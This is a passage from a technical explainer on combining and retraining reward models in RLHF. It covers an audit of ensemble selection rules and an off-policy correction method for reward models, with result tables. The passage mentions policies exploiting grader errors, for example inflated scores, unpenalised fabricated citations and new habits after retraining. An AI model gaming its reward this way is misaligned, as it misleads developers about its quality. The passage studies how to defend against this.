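In their test on school mathematics problems, described earlier, Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for choosing among 32 answers with all five graders. They fitted the weights on one set of problems and tested them on 120 others:

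| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Weights from the covariance matrix | 10.8% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

No rule reliably beat the plain mean. The last three did better by one problem out of 120, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points.

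The test could easily have missed a useful improvement, because most problems had no correct answer among the 32. The data don't rule out a gain of 4.2 points, which would raise the number of correct choices by more than 40%.

The rules differed more clearly in how much they inflated the chosen response's score. Using only the best single grader inflated it significantly more than using the plain mean. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that inflated it less than the mean did, but the difference was not significant.

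These results are compatible with the gains from the rubric studies. The audit used the same covariance weights for every problem, whereas the rubric studies changed the weights from one response to the next. The audit's minimum and penalty rules did depend on each response's scores, but the audit tested them only on choosing among finished answers, while the rubric studies trained policies.

### Repairing the grader

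Instead of giving a failing grader less weight, a developer can retrain it for the responses it now has to score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels. They reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a comparison between y⁺ and y⁻, the weight is

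π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / (π₀(y⁺ | x) π₀(y⁻ | x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the model that wrote the responses. If the current policy is twice as likely to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. Training on the weighted data estimates the loss that the reward model would have on comparisons between the current policy's own responses.

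The correction matters when a reward model can't fit human preferences on all responses at once. Ordinary training then finds the best fit for the starting model's responses, and even unlimited data from the starting model would not give the best fit for the new responses.

The weights vary enormously for long responses. If the policy has become 10% more likely to write each word in two 50-word responses, the comparison between them gets a weight of about 14,000. A few comparisons can then dominate the training. If one of 1,000 comparisons has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the data are only about as informative as four equally weighted comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces 14,000 to 1.01 and makes the correction very slight.

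Even so, the complete method worked well. It retrains the reward model after every 100,000 responses and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. On Reddit summaries, with a gold model as the judge, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. A separate single-run comparison suggests where the gain came from:

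| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, with no change to the reward model. The reweighting may have contributed the rest, but the evidence is weak because each row is based on one run.

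Reweighting can't add information that the old comparisons lack. If none of them contains a fabricated citation, no choice of weights will train the reward model to penalise one. Fresh labels on the current policy's responses can add the missing information, so Ackermann and colleagues name them as the direct alternative, though a slow and expensive one. The labelling also has to be repeated as the policy changes. When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the habits of one policy, the next policy developed new ones.

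### Choosing for a particular input

On familiar inputs, the plain mean is a reasonable default, because the audit found no clearly better rule. Weights are worth fitting when one grader is much worse than the others, as Gemini was in the HealthBench experiment. A hundred exact labels are enough to detect this. For normally distributed errors, they give each grader's variance to within about 14%, so errors of 0.5 and 2 would be easy to tell apart. Smaller differences are harder to estimate and matter less.

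When graders disagree about a few responses to a prompt, dropping those responses has the best support from the 2026 training experiments, though the right limit is uncertain. A developer who wants the policy to avoid such responses can subtract a penalty instead, but the benefits of this were inconsistent in earlier experiments. When graders disagree about most of the responses to a prompt, the developer should drop the prompt or scale down its advantages after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This recommendation is based only on the algebra above, because none of the three 2026 studies tested it.

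When graders agree on an unfamiliar input, changing their weights makes no difference. The developer needs another way to detect a possible error, such as the novelty measure used in caution, and could use it to reduce the whole prompt's influence on training. This limits the damage from an error the graders share, but slows learning on new subjects where they are right.

Only labels from outside the ensemble can show whether graders that agree are correct or share an error. The developer should collect some of these labels on a random sample of the policy's highest-scoring responses, including those on which the graders agree. Choosing comparisons by disagreement did not beat random choice in Gleave and Irving's experiments, and it would tend to miss shared errors. If a shared error affects 5% of the high-scoring responses, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one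 example.
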